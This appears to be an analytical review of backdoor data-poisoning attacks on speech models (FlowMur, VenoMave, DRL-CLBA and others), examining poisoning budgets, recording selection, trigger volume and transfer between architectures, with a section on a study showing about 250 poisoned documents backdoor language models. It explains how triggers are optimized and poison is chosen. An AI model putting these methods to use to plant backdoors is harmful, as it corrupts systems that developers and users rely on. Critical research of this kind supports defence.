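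The same amount of PGD can push a recording that is hard to classify further towards *activate* than an easy one. In the two-feature classifier, *r*, the evidence for the correct word in a poisoned clip, starts lower for a hard recording and is easier to make negative. With 5% of the class poisoned, the attack succeeded 79.5% of the time using the hardest recordings and 21.0% using randomly selected ones. The *CATS* attack chooses its recordings in much the same way.

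Li Xinyuan and colleagues noticed that the model trained without poison already misclassified about 1% of the "deactivate" training recordings as "activate", and they considered these prime targets. If the attacker poisons the hardest 1.5%, the surrogate had perhaps misclassified two thirds of the selected recordings before PGD changed anything. Some could be mumbled or cut off at the start. If a person would also hear "activate" in them, their labels were already doubtful, and the attack on those recordings would be close to dirty-label poisoning. Nobody has reported listening to them to check.

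The ranking is also a rough measure of what the attacker wants. A high loss means the surrogate assigns a low probability to the correct label, but it may favour an action other than *activate*. Li Xinyuan and colleagues mention two alternatives for future work: counting the PGD steps each recording needs and looking at how the recordings cluster.

### The same attack with ten random seeds

Li Xinyuan and colleagues report a success rate of 99.3% with only 1.5% of the eligible recordings poisoned. (The abstract describes this as 1.5% of the training data, which would be a larger number of recordings.) They repeated the attack ten times with different random seeds to check its reliability, and the success rate averaged 71.7%, with a standard deviation of 28.3 percentage points.

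A run's success rate can't exceed 100%, so with this average and spread, at least one of the ten runs must have been below 47%. The drop from 99.3% is unsurprising, because the researchers picked their best result at a low poisoning rate, and the best of several results is usually partly due to luck. At poisoning rates below 2.5%, the success rate had jumped between less than 25% and nearly 100%.

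When they repeated the attack at a 10% poisoning rate, the average was 93.5% and the standard deviation was only 4.4 points. Even this average is lower than the 99.8% in the table and abstract.

They attribute the variation to randomness in the victim's training, which affects how well the PGD perturbations transfer from the surrogate. This uncertainty is a serious drawback for an attacker, because the victim may train the final model only once and the attacker can't choose the seed.

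The results in the table appear to come from one training run each, so chance variation between runs would be enough to explain four odd results. The ranked attack succeeded less often at 5% poisoning (79.5%) than at 1.5% (99.3%). Poisoning the easiest recordings gave 35.1% success at 5% and 15.5% at 10%, although doubling the amount of poison shouldn't weaken an attack. At 5%, the easiest recordings also did better than a random selection, contrary to the reasoning behind the ranking. Dirty-label success fell from 99.5% to 94.7% as the poisoning rate rose from 2% to 5%.

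For the same reason, the gap between 79.5% and 21.0% is less conclusive than it looks. If runs at 5% vary as much as those at 1.5%, the difference between two runs of the same attack has a standard deviation of 40 points, so a 58-point gap could occasionally arise by chance.

Lower poisoning rates give better evidence for ranking. The ranked attack averaged 71.7% over ten runs at 1.5%, while the random attack stayed at about the no-poison level in its runs at 1% and 2%. The random attack would be unlikely to fail at both rates if random recordings worked as well as hard ones. At 10%, the hardest recordings and the random selection were too close to separate, but the easiest recordings lagged by more than 80 points, far more than the variation across repeated runs at that rate. The choice of recordings therefore probably matters, though nobody has measured by how much.

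### How loud the horn is, and when it sounds

Li Xinyuan and colleagues varied the horn's volume separately in training and testing, using the ranked attack with 10% poisoned. A higher decibel value means a quieter horn.

| Horn in testing | Trained with horn at 20 dB | Trained at 30 dB | Trained at 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 99.8% | 99.5% | 5.9% |
| 30 dB | 99.4% | 90.5% | 4.5% |
| 40 dB | 67.0% | 32.4% | 3.8% |
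| 50 dB | 10.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

A quiet horn triggers the attack more reliably if the horn in the training data was louder. With the test horn at 40 dB, the attack succeeded 67.0% of the time when the training horn was at 20 dB and 32.4% when it was at 30 dB (higher values mean a quieter horn). An attacker who wants to use a quiet horn in the victim's home therefore has to put a louder one in the training data, where it is easier to notice.

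The model hardly learned the horn when it was at 40 dB in training. Playing it at a hundred times the power in testing raised the success rate only to 5.9%, as expected from the two-feature classifier. The PGD perturbation may have contributed to the failure. If its limit was still 30 dB, it could have had ten times the power of the 40 dB horn, and the victim's model might have used traces of this distortion to predict the label instead of the horn.

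The attack also worked best when the horn always came at the start of the utterance. Li Xinyuan and colleagues connect this with the action being the first element of the output. Another possible reason is that English speakers often start a command with the action word, so a horn at the start overlaps the word the attacker wants the model to misread. Testing a horn at the start of commands that end with the action word, such as "lights on", could help to separate the two explanations. Either way, an attacker in a room would have to sound the horn just as the person begins to speak, whereas FlowMur's random positions make such timing unnecessary.

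### Longer recordings in FlowMur

The Johns Hopkins attack appears to be the only published clean-label backdoor attack on a model that outputs intents as a sequence. Huang and colleagues didn't test DRL-CLBA on intents. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a target speaker's ordinary voice activates the backdoor, even in systems where a speech recognizer passes its output to other software. But the attacker fine-tunes the model directly, which requires far more access than poisoning a dataset.

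Lan and colleagues tested FlowMur on Fluent Speech Commands, using 18 phrases such as "put on the music" and "bedroom heat up". They treated each phrase as a single class. The victim's model chose among eight of the phrases, and the other ten were used for the attacker's auxiliary data. The test can therefore show whether an optimized trigger works on longer recordings, but not whether it can change the action without changing the object.

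Most of the recordings lasted two to four seconds, and the trigger lasted 1.5 seconds. Lan and colleagues kept their other default settings, including a target-class poisoning rate of 70%.

| Trigger | Attack success rate | Benign accuracy (94.50% without poison) |
|---|---|---|
| Whistle, fixed position | 9.19% | 95.05% |
| Whistle, random position | 43.59% | 94.77% |
| Optimized, random position | 89.05% | 94.06% |

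Compared with single words, the optimized trigger had about the same lead, 45 points, but its success rate was about 10 points lower. Recording length probably doesn't explain the lower rate, because the trigger did almost as well in speaker recognition as on single words, even though the speaker recordings lasted from three to more than ten seconds.

A shortage of data may be a better explanation. Fluent Speech Commands has only about 100 recordings of each phrase, too few to train a good model, so Lan and colleagues expanded about 1,900 recordings into 51,624 clips. They made 27 versions of each recording by combining three variations each of volume, pitch and speed. With their usual split between training and testing, 70% of the target class would be almost 1,300 poisoned clips, all derived from about 100 recordings of one phrase.

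These copies make the test less realistic. Lan and colleagues seem to have added the trigger after making them, so every poisoned clip contained it at its original pitch and speed. An attacker who contributes recordings to a dataset would add the trigger before the developer makes copies, so the copying would change the pitch and speed of the trigger along with the speech. Nobody has tested whether FlowMur still works after that. If Lan and colleagues also divided the clips into training and test sets after copying, most test clips would have near-duplicates in the training set, which would make the benign accuracy too high.

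Lan and colleagues expect FlowMur to work on any command classifier, however long the recordings are. They are less confident about transcription models, which are more complex and take much more computation to backdoor. To address this, they suggest modifying the model's architecture or loss function, which an attacker who can only alter recordings cannot do.

### VenoMave and the single chosen utterance

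The first poisoning attack on a speech recognizer, *VenoMave* (Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020), had no trigger, meaning that the attacker adds nothing to the recording at test time. Instead, the attacker chooses one recording in advance, for example a particular person saying "eight", and poisons the training data so that the finished model will transcribe it as "nine". *Poison Frogs* had posed the same problem for images.

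The victim was a hybrid recognizer. A neural network estimates which state, or stretch of a word, each frame of the recording belongs to. In one of the paper's examples, "eight" has five states and "nine" has three. A hidden Markov model, which describes the order states can follow, then finds the most probable sequence of states and converts it into words. To turn "eight" into "nine", the attacker has to change the estimated state of several consecutive frames.

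Aghakhani and colleagues split this into one small attack per frame. They first chose a plausible sequence of "nine" states, based on how often each state occurs in the training data. For each frame of the target recording, they then selected training frames that really belonged to the desired state and altered them to minimize

(1/2*M*) ∑<sub>*m*</sub> ‖ *φ*<sub>*m*</sub>(*z*) − (1/*P*) ∑<sub>*p*</sub> *φ*<sub>*m*</sub>(*u*<sub>*p*</sub>) ‖² / ‖ *φ*<sub>*m*</sub>(*z*) ‖²

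Here *z* is the target frame, *u*<sub>1</sub> to *u*<sub>*P*</sub> are the poisoned frames, and *φ*<sub>*m*</sub> gives the feature vector in the *m*th of *M* surrogates. The formula moves the average of the poisoned frames onto the target frame, as *Bullseye Polytope* does for images. The poisoned frames keep their correct state, so a model that learns them should assign the target frame to the same state. The attacker uses more poisoned frames against a common "eight" state than against a rare one, because the poison competes with the unaltered frames of that state.

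In each round, the attacker trains all the surrogates from scratch on the current poisoned dataset and then adjusts the poison. If retraining undoes the collision, as it did in *Poison Frogs*, the attacker can see this and correct for it.

On TIDIGITS, a collection of spoken digits, the attack worked for 26 of 30 chosen recordings (86.67%). The altered audio totaled 25 seconds, or 0.17% of the training set, but it was spread in short fragments across an average of 388 recordings. The attacker therefore had to tamper with about 4.5% of the 8,623 training utterances to redirect a single recording.

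The attack succeeded more often with more surrogates, rising from 43.33% of the time with one to 76.67% with two and 86.67% with eight. Each figure comes from only 30 attempts, but the difference between one and eight surrogates is unlikely to be due to chance. Using more surrogates may also reduce the instability at Johns Hopkins, where Li Xinyuan and colleagues computed their changes on only one. Changes that mislead eight networks with different random seeds should be more likely to mislead a ninth.

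Aghakhani and colleagues illustrate their method with a recording of "382" that the model should transcribe as "392". Changing one digit in this way would be a close precedent for changing one element of an intent. But each target recording in their experiments contained a single digit, so they didn't test whether the neighbouring digits would still be transcribed correctly.

They also attacked a recognizer trained on the 35 words of Speech Commands, altering about 1,400 clips per attack. They report a success rate of 80%, but they list four of the 15 attacks as failures, which makes the rate 73%.

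The changes to the poisoned frames were loud, with the speech only about 1.6 times as powerful, but they lasted no more than a fifth of a second in each recording. Aghakhani and colleagues asked 23 people to write down what they heard, and the listeners gave the original words for 87% of the poisoned recordings. The researchers concluded that some of the rest couldn't count as clean-label, and argued that anyone who claims poisoned recordings are clean-label should first run a similar test. Li Xinyuan and colleagues report no listening test, although their ranked attack selects the recordings that are hardest for a model to interpret.

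## How few poisoned recordings are enough?

A few hundred poisoned recordings appear to be enough for a fairly reliable clean-label attack on a speech model. Two attacks reportedly succeeded with a few dozen, but one had results that varied widely between training runs, and the other's poisoning rate is unclear. Researchers usually give a percentage instead of a number of recordings, and they calculate it from different totals.

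### Percentages of different totals

If a training set has 20,000 recordings in ten equal classes, an attacker who poisons 200 recordings of one word has poisoned 1% of the set and 10% of that word's recordings. A reader who mistakes one figure for the other will be wrong by a factor of ten, or by a factor of 35 if there are 35 equal classes.

Lan and colleagues state that FlowMur's poisoning rate is a share of the target class. The victim in their main experiment had 35,628 recordings of ten words and trained on 64% of them, or about 2,280 per word if the words were equally common. The lowest rate, 10%, is therefore about 230 recordings. These are also about 1% of the whole training set, so another researcher could have called the same experiment "1% poisoning".

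VenoMave's 0.17% is a share of a third total, the duration of the audio.

In dirty-label poisoning, the poisoned recordings come from other classes, so a poisoning rate expressed as a percentage of the target class has no obvious meaning. Li Xinyuan and colleagues used a percentage of the source class instead. The same percentage therefore means the same number of recordings in their dirty-label and clean-label attacks only if "activate" and "deactivate" commands are equally common in the training set.

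### The 1.5% at Johns Hopkins

The abstract by Li Xinyuan and colleagues gives the 1.5% as a share of the training data, which would be about 350 poisoned recordings out of 23,132. The body of the paper gives it as a share of the eligible recordings instead.

The figure in the body must be lower because the attacker can poison only *deactivate* recordings. The researchers don't say how many there are. An intent has about 750 training recordings on average, so 1.5% is about 11 recordings for each intent with the action *deactivate*. If six of the 31 intents have that action, the attacker poisoned about 70 recordings, a fifth of what the abstract implies.

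The body of the paper is probably right, since the attack selects recordings only from the target class. If so, the abstract overstates how many recordings were poisoned. It describes the 10% setting the same way, which would mean 2,300 recordings instead of about 450.

The definition of "eligible" has a smaller problem. In the researchers' formula, a recording is eligible if the surrogate model classifies it as "deactivate", whatever its label. Taken literally, this would exclude the roughly 1% of "deactivate" recordings that the surrogate mistakes for "activate". Excluding them would hardly change the total, but the researchers consider them prime targets, and the ranked attack tries to find them. The researchers presumably used the labels instead.

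### Two readings of DRL-CLBA's 0.8%

Huang and colleagues poisoned 0.8% of the recordings, but it is unclear whether that is a share of the whole dataset or of the target class. Speech Commands has 96,783 recordings by Lan and colleagues' count, so 0.8% of the whole dataset would be about 770 recordings, or 28% of the recordings of an average word. The same share of the target class would be about 22. If each participant contributes five recordings of a word, as in Warden's collection, an attacker would need to control the recordings of about 150 participants in the first case and about four in the second.

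Their method section supports the lower number. In it, the attacker applies the trained program to "a randomly selected portion of the target class dataset", and the poisoning rate sets the size of that portion. But the section also describes the attacker injecting "a significant volume" of poisoned samples, which is an odd way to refer to 22 clips among nearly 97,000.

The speaker-recognition results make the lower number harder to believe. One dataset contains 18,354 utterances by 50 speakers, or about 370 per speaker, and the other is almost the same size. If the rate was 0.8% of the target class, the attacker altered three recordings in each dataset and still achieved average success rates of 89.9% and 88.8%. If the rate was 0.8% of the whole dataset, the attacker altered about 150 recordings in each, or 40% of the target speaker's. This argument assumes that the rate was the same in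 every experiment, but Huang and colleagues give 0.8% for "three datasets" and used seven, so they may have chosen a different rate for speaker recognition.

They also varied the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 2.0% on Speech Commands. The attack succeeded more than 65% of the time at poisoning rates below 1%, and its success rate levelled off as the poisoning rate approached 2%. This range is either 14 to 55 recordings or 480 to 1,900, depending on the denominator.

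Their formula for the final training set adds the poisoned recordings to the original data without removing the recordings they were made from. If they did this in practice, the model also trained on the unaltered version of every poisoned recording. The same would happen if an attacker uploaded extra recordings, but not if the attacker altered recordings already in the dataset.

### Budgets when the attacker can change labels

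Dirty-label attacks help show how much keeping labels correct adds to the number of poisoned recordings needed. In *PBSM*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested an earlier version of their pitch attack, with the same five-semitone rise and short, high-pitched signal. They report an average success rate close to 90% on three keyword spotters with less than 1% of the training data poisoned. Their training set had about 21,300 recordings, so 1% is about 213. They tested 50, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 poisoned recordings, which suggests that the reported result comes from the test with 200. They repeated each experiment five times.

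The number of poisoned recordings needed also depended on the network. At poisoning rates below 1%, the high-pitched signal alone and an ultrasonic pulse each had almost no effect on a network with an LSTM layer. Raising the pitch of the whole clip worked better. A number that is enough for one architecture may therefore be too small for another, even with the same trigger and dataset.

*SPBA* (Yao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports the number of poisoned recordings instead of a rate. Its attack, also dirty-label, uses a speech-generating model to repeat a recording's words in a different voice or with a different emotion, such as anger. Each voice or emotion is a separate trigger, and the attacker divides the poisoned recordings among three or five triggers. On Speech Commands, the attacker needed 300 to 360 recordings for three triggers and 400 to 500 for five, or about 80 to 120 per trigger.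 All the success rates were above 99%.

These low numbers depend on a change to the training procedure. With ordinary training, the same attack took 750 to 900 recordings for three triggers and 1,000 to 1,250 for five, and success was slightly lower. To reduce the number, Yao and colleagues calculated a separate loss for the ordinary task and for each trigger, then combined the gradients using weights *λ*<sub>*i*</sub> that minimize

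‖ ∑<sub>*i*</sub> *λ*<sub>*i*</sub> ∇*ℓ*<sub>*i*</sub> ‖², where the weights add up to 1 and none is negative

The paper requires each weight to be at least 1, which is impossible for several weights that add up to 1. Suppose two losses have gradients at right angles, one three times as long as the other. The rule gives the longer gradient a weight of 0.1 and the shorter one 0.9, so a small training step lowers both losses by the same amount. This prevents the ordinary task from dominating training when the trigger occurs in only a few recordings.

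An attacker who only contributes recordings can't do this, because the program needs information about which recordings contain which trigger, and the attacker has to choose the loss function. Yao and colleagues give their attacker control of the loss function.

Yao and colleagues also tested earlier attacks. The position-independent attack by Shi and colleagues, which uses an optimized trigger, needed 300 to 350 recordings and succeeded about 94% of the time. Cai and colleagues' pitch attack needed the same number but succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The original pitch study based its figure on only about 200 recordings. The numbers differ partly because Yao and colleagues looked for the number of recordings that gave the best success rate, while Cai and colleagues reported the success rate with the number of recordings kept below a fixed limit.

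### The numbers side by side

Figures in italics are estimates. A dash means that a target-class rate doesn't apply.

| Attack | Published rate | Poisoned recordings | Share of training set | Share of target class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Labels kept** | | | | | |
| Lan and colleagues, default | 70% of target class | *1,600* | *7%* | 70% | 99.8% |
| Lan and colleagues, lowest rate | 10% of target class | *230* | *1%* | 10% | Over 80% |
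| Li Xinyuan and colleagues, hardest recordings | 1.5% of eligible recordings | *70* | *0.3%* | 1.5% | 71.7% (mean of ten runs) |
| The same, as the abstract describes it | 1.5% of training data | *350* | 1.5% | *8%* | – |
| Li Xinyuan and colleagues, higher rate | 10% of eligible recordings | *450* | *2%* | 10% | 93.5% (mean of ten runs) |
| Huang and colleagues, if share of whole set | 0.8% | *770* | 0.8% | *28%* | 88.1% |
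| Huang and colleagues, if share of target class | 0.8% | *22* | *0.02%* | 0.8% | 88.1% |
| **Labels changed** | | | | | |
| Cai and colleagues | Under 1% of training data | *Under 213* | Under 1% | – | Close to 90% |
| Yao and colleagues, three or five triggers | None | 300–500 | *0.3–0.5%* | – | Over 99% |

The estimates assume that words are equally common in Speech Commands, that six of the 31 intents contain *deactivate*, and that Yao and colleagues used all 35 words. Huang and colleagues don't report how much data they held back for testing, so the two estimates for their preprint don't subtract a test set. If they held back a fifth of the data, both estimates would fall by a fifth.

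At its lowest rate, FlowMur poisoned about as many recordings as the pitch attack with changed labels, and both used ten words from Speech Commands. An optimized trigger with correct labels therefore did nearly as well as a designated trigger with changed ones. The later clean-label version of the pitch attack probably took about 2,100 recordings and succeeded 81% of the time. This suggests that optimization lets an attacker poison far fewer recordings. The size of the reduction is uncertain because nobody has reported how often FlowMur's trigger works on an unpoisoned model.

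The attacks also differ in difficulty, so the 70 recordings in one row and the 230 in another are not directly comparable. The Johns Hopkins attacker had to redirect one action to one other action, while FlowMur's had to redirect nine different words.

### Choosing which recordings to poison

The Johns Hopkins attacker reached the lower number by poisoning the recordings that the surrogate found hardest. He, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, used a similar method on images. They trained a surrogate on the unpoisoned training set and recorded the probability it gave each class. They then poisoned the images for which

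| P(true class) − P(target class) | ≤ *ε*

If the target is "dog" and *ε* is 0.2, an image that the surrogate scores as 48% cat and 45% dog qualifies because it is close to the boundary between those classes. A clear picture of a cat is too far from the boundary to qualify.

They aimed to make the poison harder to detect, not to use less of it. With 0.2% of CIFAR-10 poisoned (100 images), choosing boundary images made their dirty-label attacks less successful when there was no defence. Averaged over five runs, the success rate of a corner patch fell from 99.9% with randomly chosen images to 93.6% with boundary images, and the success rate of a pattern blended into the whole image fell from 89.7% to 86.5%.

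The two-feature classifier shows why selection can weaken a dirty-label attack. To fit a clear "activate" clip that contains a whistle and is labeled *deactivate*, the classifier must give the whistle a weight of 2. If the clip already sounds almost like "deactivate", with a word value of −0.1 instead of −1, a weight of 1.1 is enough. A new "activate" command with the whistle then scores +0.1 instead of +1.

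With correct labels, the effect reverses, because a clip in which the word is already weak makes the classifier rely more on the whistle.

He and colleagues also applied their selection method to the clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues. Success fell from 90.3% to 87.2%, although this reasoning predicts an improvement. Their rule doesn't work as written for clean labels, because the true class of a poisoned image is also the target class, so the difference is always zero and every image qualifies. They must have adapted the rule, and the result may depend on how. There was also little room for improvement at 90%, whereas random selection in the Johns Hopkins experiment hardly worked at low poisoning rates.

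For comparison, He and colleagues used another selection method that does aim for a stronger attack. It trains a surrogate on a random set of poisoned images, keeps the images that the surrogate repeatedly learns and then forgets, and replaces the others with new random ones. This raised the success rate of Turner and colleagues' attack from 90.3% to 92.1% and that of the blended pattern from 89.7% to 93.1%. The improvement is small given that the method takes ten rounds of 60 passes through the data, compared with 60 passes in total for the boundary method.

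Selection also requires more access to the data. The attackers in the studies by He and colleagues and by Johns Hopkins can both read the entire unpoisoned training set. The 70 hardest "deactivate" recordings probably come from many different speakers, so the attacker must also be able to alter other people's contributions. A participant who has contributed five recordings of "stop" has almost nothing to choose from. The smallest budgets therefore require unusually broad access, and they are weak evidence of what an ordinary contributor could do.

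### Does the number matter, or the share?

Collecting more clean data makes a dataset safer if the attacker must poison a fixed share of it, because the attacker then needs more poisoned recordings, but it gives little protection if a fixed number is enough.

Most speech experiments can't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned recordings or on their share of the dataset, because researchers raise the poisoning rate in a dataset of fixed size, which increases both.

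A large experiment on language models did separate them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), using more text for the larger ones. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by random tokens. The attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish after the phrase but wrote normally without it.

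The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so their share fell by a factor of about 22 without weakening the attack. The researchers trained 72 models in this experiment, with three random seeds for each combination of settings.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share when Souly and colleagues varied the amount of data without changing the model's size. They trained their two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter model with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. Keeping the size fixed is useful because larger models learn from fewer examples, which might have compensated for the lower share of poisoned examples in their training data.

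These results don't show that 250 recordings, or any other fixed number, would be enough for speech. The attacker in Souly and colleagues' study writes both the trigger and the gibberish that the model learns to predict after it. This resembles dirty-label poisoning because nothing else in the document predicts the gibberish, whereas in a clean-label recording the spoken word already predicts the label.

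In the two-feature classifier, one mislabelled clip can be enough however many clean clips there are, but with correct labels and gradient training, the overall poisoning rate limits the whistle's weight. Real networks are more complicated, but a similar effect is plausible because more clean recordings of "deactivate" would teach the model the word more thoroughly and leave less error for the trigger to correct.

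The number 250 also depends on how often the model sees each example. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned for one pass through the data, while Yao and colleagues trained their keyword spotters for 60 passes, so with 100 poisoned recordings the model encountered a trigger 6,000 times. Souly and colleagues found that putting more poisoned examples into each training step made the attack less efficient, so they suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive steps that include poison.

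Tests by Lan and colleagues give a partial answer for speech. They varied the amount of auxiliary data, so the victim's dataset grew from 5 to 30 words while the attacker always poisoned 70% of the recordings of one word. The number of poisoned recordings stayed roughly constant, but their share of the training set fell from 14% to 2.3%, with almost no change in the success rate. On the Persian football terms, the share fell from 17.5% to 5%, and the success rate fell by 1.4 points.

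So the overall poisoned share mattered little in that range. But the poisoned share of the target class never changed, and with over 1,000 poisoned recordings, the English attack may have had far more than it needed. A better test would keep the number of poisoned recordings at, say, 200 and add clean recordings, first of other words and then of the target word. If success fell only in the second case, the target-class rate would be the one to report.

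### What to report

Researchers who claim a small poisoning budget should report the number of poisoned recordings, their share of the training set and their share of the target class. The number is how many contributions the attacker has to control. The overall share makes it easier to compare datasets of different sizes, and the target-class share indicates how likely someone checking that class is to find the poison.

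Researchers should count original recordings, not copies with altered pitch or speed like those in FlowMur's test on longer commands. They should also state whether the poisoned recordings replace the originals or are added to them, and whose recordings the attacker could alter.

Estimating the success rate requires several training runs with different seeds, including runs without poison. Three runs are too few if results vary as much as they did at Johns Hopkins with 1.5% poisoned. The standard deviation there was 28.3 points, which would give the average of three runs a standard error of 16 points and the average of ten runs a standard error of 9. The researchers should also fix the poisoning rate before the repeated runs and report the average, not the best result.

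Li Xinyuan and colleagues nearly meet this standard for their 10% setting. They report the average of ten runs, the standard deviation, the lowest result (87.9%) and a success rate without poison, but not the number of recordings they poisoned.

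## Do optimized triggers transfer to other model architectures?

In the published tests, optimized triggers usually work on keyword spotters whose architecture differs from the surrogate's. FlowMur's English triggers succeeded more than 99% of the time when both models were convolutional, and about 93% of the time when the victim's model was recurrent. DRL-CLBA's altered recordings lost more of their effect when the architecture changed. These tests cover few architectures, and nobody appears to have tested transfer to the large pretrained encoders that many speech systems now use.

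### What can differ between the two models

A surrogate can differ from the victim's model in its architecture, its training data, or its front end, meaning the steps (such as computing MFCCs) that turn the waveform into the network's input. Even if all of these match, a different random seed produces different weights.

The three main clean-label studies vary different things:

| | Lan and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Li Xinyuan and colleagues |
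|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | All pairings of four networks | ResNet-50 as the unfamiliar victim | Same |
| Training data | Different words from the same collection, plus the target word | Speech Commands for both | Same recordings, before poisoning |
| Front end | Same MFCC settings | Not stated | Presumably the same |
| Random seed | Not stated | Not stated | Different |

Li Xinyuan and colleagues call transfer a "crucial assumption" of their attack, but they test only its mildest form, transfer to a model trained with a different random seed. Their attacker knows the training recipe, which an outsider would rarely know about a company's model. Even with a shared recipe, success varied widely between seeds when they poisoned few recordings. At low poisoning rates, a single training run on a new architecture therefore isn't enough to tell whether the architecture or the seed caused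 a drop in success.

### Why a trigger can work on an unfamiliar model

Suppose both models are linear. The surrogate scores a clip *x* for the word "stop" as *u* · *x*, and the victim's model scores it as *v* · *x*, with one weight for each of the 16,000 readings. Of all triggers with the same energy, the one that raises the surrogate's score most is a multiple of *u*. It raises the score of the victim's model by

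*v* · *δ* = ‖*v*‖ ‖*δ*‖ cos *θ*

where *θ* is the angle between *u* and *v*. A trigger computed on the victim's own model would have cos *θ* = 1, so cos *θ* is the share of the effect that transfers. For two random lists of 16,000 weights, the cosine would typically be about 0.008 in either direction, and almost nothing would transfer.

But the weights aren't random, and two models that learned "stop" from similar recordings probably both respond to the hiss at its start. If this makes the cosine 0.3, the trigger keeps 30% of its effect. Lan and colleagues use a surrogate for the same reason, saying that models trained on data from the same distribution usually behave similarly.

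An attack on a finished model depends entirely on this overlap. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) measured it for speech recognizers pretrained on unlabelled speech and then fine-tuned on transcripts. The attacker has no knowledge of the recognizer and tries to make it output chosen words. With the added sound at 30 dB, the attack produced 88.0% of the chosen words on Wav2Vec2-Large and 87.2% on HuBERT-Large, but only 21.7% on WavLM-Base. The low figure may not be due to architecture, because the WavLM recognizer also had different pretraining data and about a tenth as much transcribed speech.

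A poisoning attacker has a second chance, because the victim's model trains on the trigger. In the linear example, one training step on a poisoned "stop" clip changes *v* by *ηe*(*x* + *δ*), where *η* is the step size and *e* is the model's remaining error. Its response to the trigger, *v* · *δ*, therefore rises by

*ηe*( ‖*δ*‖² + *x* · *δ* )

If the word and the trigger don't overlap, the second term is zero, but the first still turns *v* towards the trigger, even if the surrogate and the victim's model have nothing in common. The gain from each clip is small, since at 30 dB ‖*δ*‖² is a thousandth of ‖*x*‖² and the error is low when labels are correct. These gains can add up over many clips, which is presumably how FlowMur's whistle baseline reached 57% without a surrogate.

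How much an attacker loses when transfer fails depends on what the attack puts in the recordings. FlowMur's poisoned clips contain the trigger, so the victim's model can still learn it as it would learn an ordinary sound such as a whistle. In the Johns Hopkins attack, the victim's model is unlikely to learn the car horn unless the distortion confuses that model too. DRL-CLBA depends most on transfer because its trigger never appears in the training data. If the altered recordings don't collide with the anchors in the victim's network, it has no other way to learn the trigger.

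### Sixteen pairs of models

Lan and colleagues tested every combination of four networks as surrogate and victim, keeping their default settings. The networks were a small and a large plain convolutional network, a ResNet (a convolutional network with shortcuts that carry signals past some layers), and a recurrent network. Each cell gives the attack success rate on Speech Commands, then on the Persian football terms.

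| Victim's model | Small convolutional surrogate | Large convolutional surrogate | ResNet surrogate | Recurrent surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 99.06% / 99.10% | 99.33% / 99.95% | 99.67% / 98.10% | 95.87% / 86.71% |
| Large convolutional | 99.83% / 98.29% | 99.87% / 99.90% | 99.83% / 96.48% | 97.34% / 92.57% |
| ResNet | 99.95% / 98.24% | 99.92% / 97.29% | 99.94% / 98.90% | 96.88% / 91.71% |
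| Recurrent | 93.68% / 78.33% | 92.85% / 92.57% | 93.95% / 86.10% | 93.09% / 91.43% |

Benign accuracy stayed within 0.7 percentage points of the unpoisoned model's in all 32 cases.

Among the convolutional networks, knowing the victim's architecture gave the attacker almost no advantage. On Speech Commands, attack success averaged 99.6% when the trigger was optimized on the victim's architecture and 99.8% when it was optimized on a different one. On the Persian terms, the averages were 99.3% and 98.1%. Even when the architectures matched, the two models differed because the target word was the only word they had both trained on.

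Attack success on Speech Commands fell to between 92.85% and 93.95% when the victim model was recurrent. The lowest rate overall was 78.33%, on the Persian dataset with a small convolutional surrogate and a recurrent victim. The paper's text gives 89.72% as the minimum for Speech Commands, but that value does not appear in the table. The minimum it gives for the Persian dataset matches the table.

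An attacker who didn't know the victim's architecture would have done best with the large convolutional surrogate, whose triggers never fell below 92.5% on either dataset. The small convolutional surrogate, which Lan and colleagues used in most of their experiments, did about as well on Speech Commands but was much less reliable on the Persian terms.

#### Mismatch, or a harder victim?

Lan and colleagues attribute the weaker results to a difference in basic units. Three of their networks use convolution and pooling, while the fourth uses recurrent units to process the sound in sequence. If this difference were the whole explanation, a recurrent surrogate should produce good triggers for a recurrent victim.

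On Speech Commands, using a recurrent surrogate against a recurrent victim didn't help. That pair reached 93.09%, slightly below the 93.5% average for convolutional surrogates attacking the same victim. The recurrent network may be harder to backdoor. Earlier experiments with designated triggers suggest the same. The rain sound needed more poisoned clips on a network with LSTM units, a kind of recurrent unit, and a short high-pitched signal barely affected an LSTM network at low poisoning rates. Those triggers weren't computed on a surrogate, so failed transfer can't explain the results.

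The recurrent network was also the worse surrogate. Its triggers averaged 96.7% on the convolutional victims, compared with 99.7% for triggers from convolutional surrogates. It was the least accurate of the four networks before any attack, at 93.78% on Speech Commands, while the others ranged from 96.06% to 97.26%. A less accurate model may give the attacker less precise information about what makes a clip sound like "stop".

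The Persian results fit the original explanation better. Against the recurrent victim, convolutional surrogates averaged 85.7% and the recurrent surrogate reached 91.43%, so matching the victim's basic units helped by about six points. But the large convolutional surrogate reached 92.57%, so matching wasn't necessary for a good result.

Testing the whistle on all four victim models would help separate the two explanations. If the whistle also did worse on the recurrent network, part of the drop would be unrelated to transfer. Lan and colleagues report the whistle's results only for the large convolutional network.

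#### What the sixteen pairs have in common

In the training data for all four victims, 70% of the target-class recordings contained the trigger. At that rate, a model might learn even a trigger that transfers poorly, and several results are so close to 100% that differences would be hard to see. The same comparison at 10% would be a harder test of transfer. The table also has no results for unpoisoned victims.

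The networks are also small by current standards. Lan and colleagues took the ResNet and the recurrent network from the official tutorials for PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. None of the four networks is a transformer, the design behind most large speech models.

The shared front end may matter more than the size. Every network received MFCCs computed with identical settings. The frames were 2,048 audio samples (128 milliseconds) long, whereas speech systems more often use frames of about 25 milliseconds. Because MFCCs discard much of the detail in a sound, many different sounds produce nearly the same input. Nothing in the optimization favors a trigger that would also resemble "stop" in shorter frames, or to a network that takes the raw waveform.

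An attacker could prepare for this by optimizing the trigger on several surrogates with different front ends. Using more surrogates made VenoMave more reliable, but FlowMur uses only one at a time.

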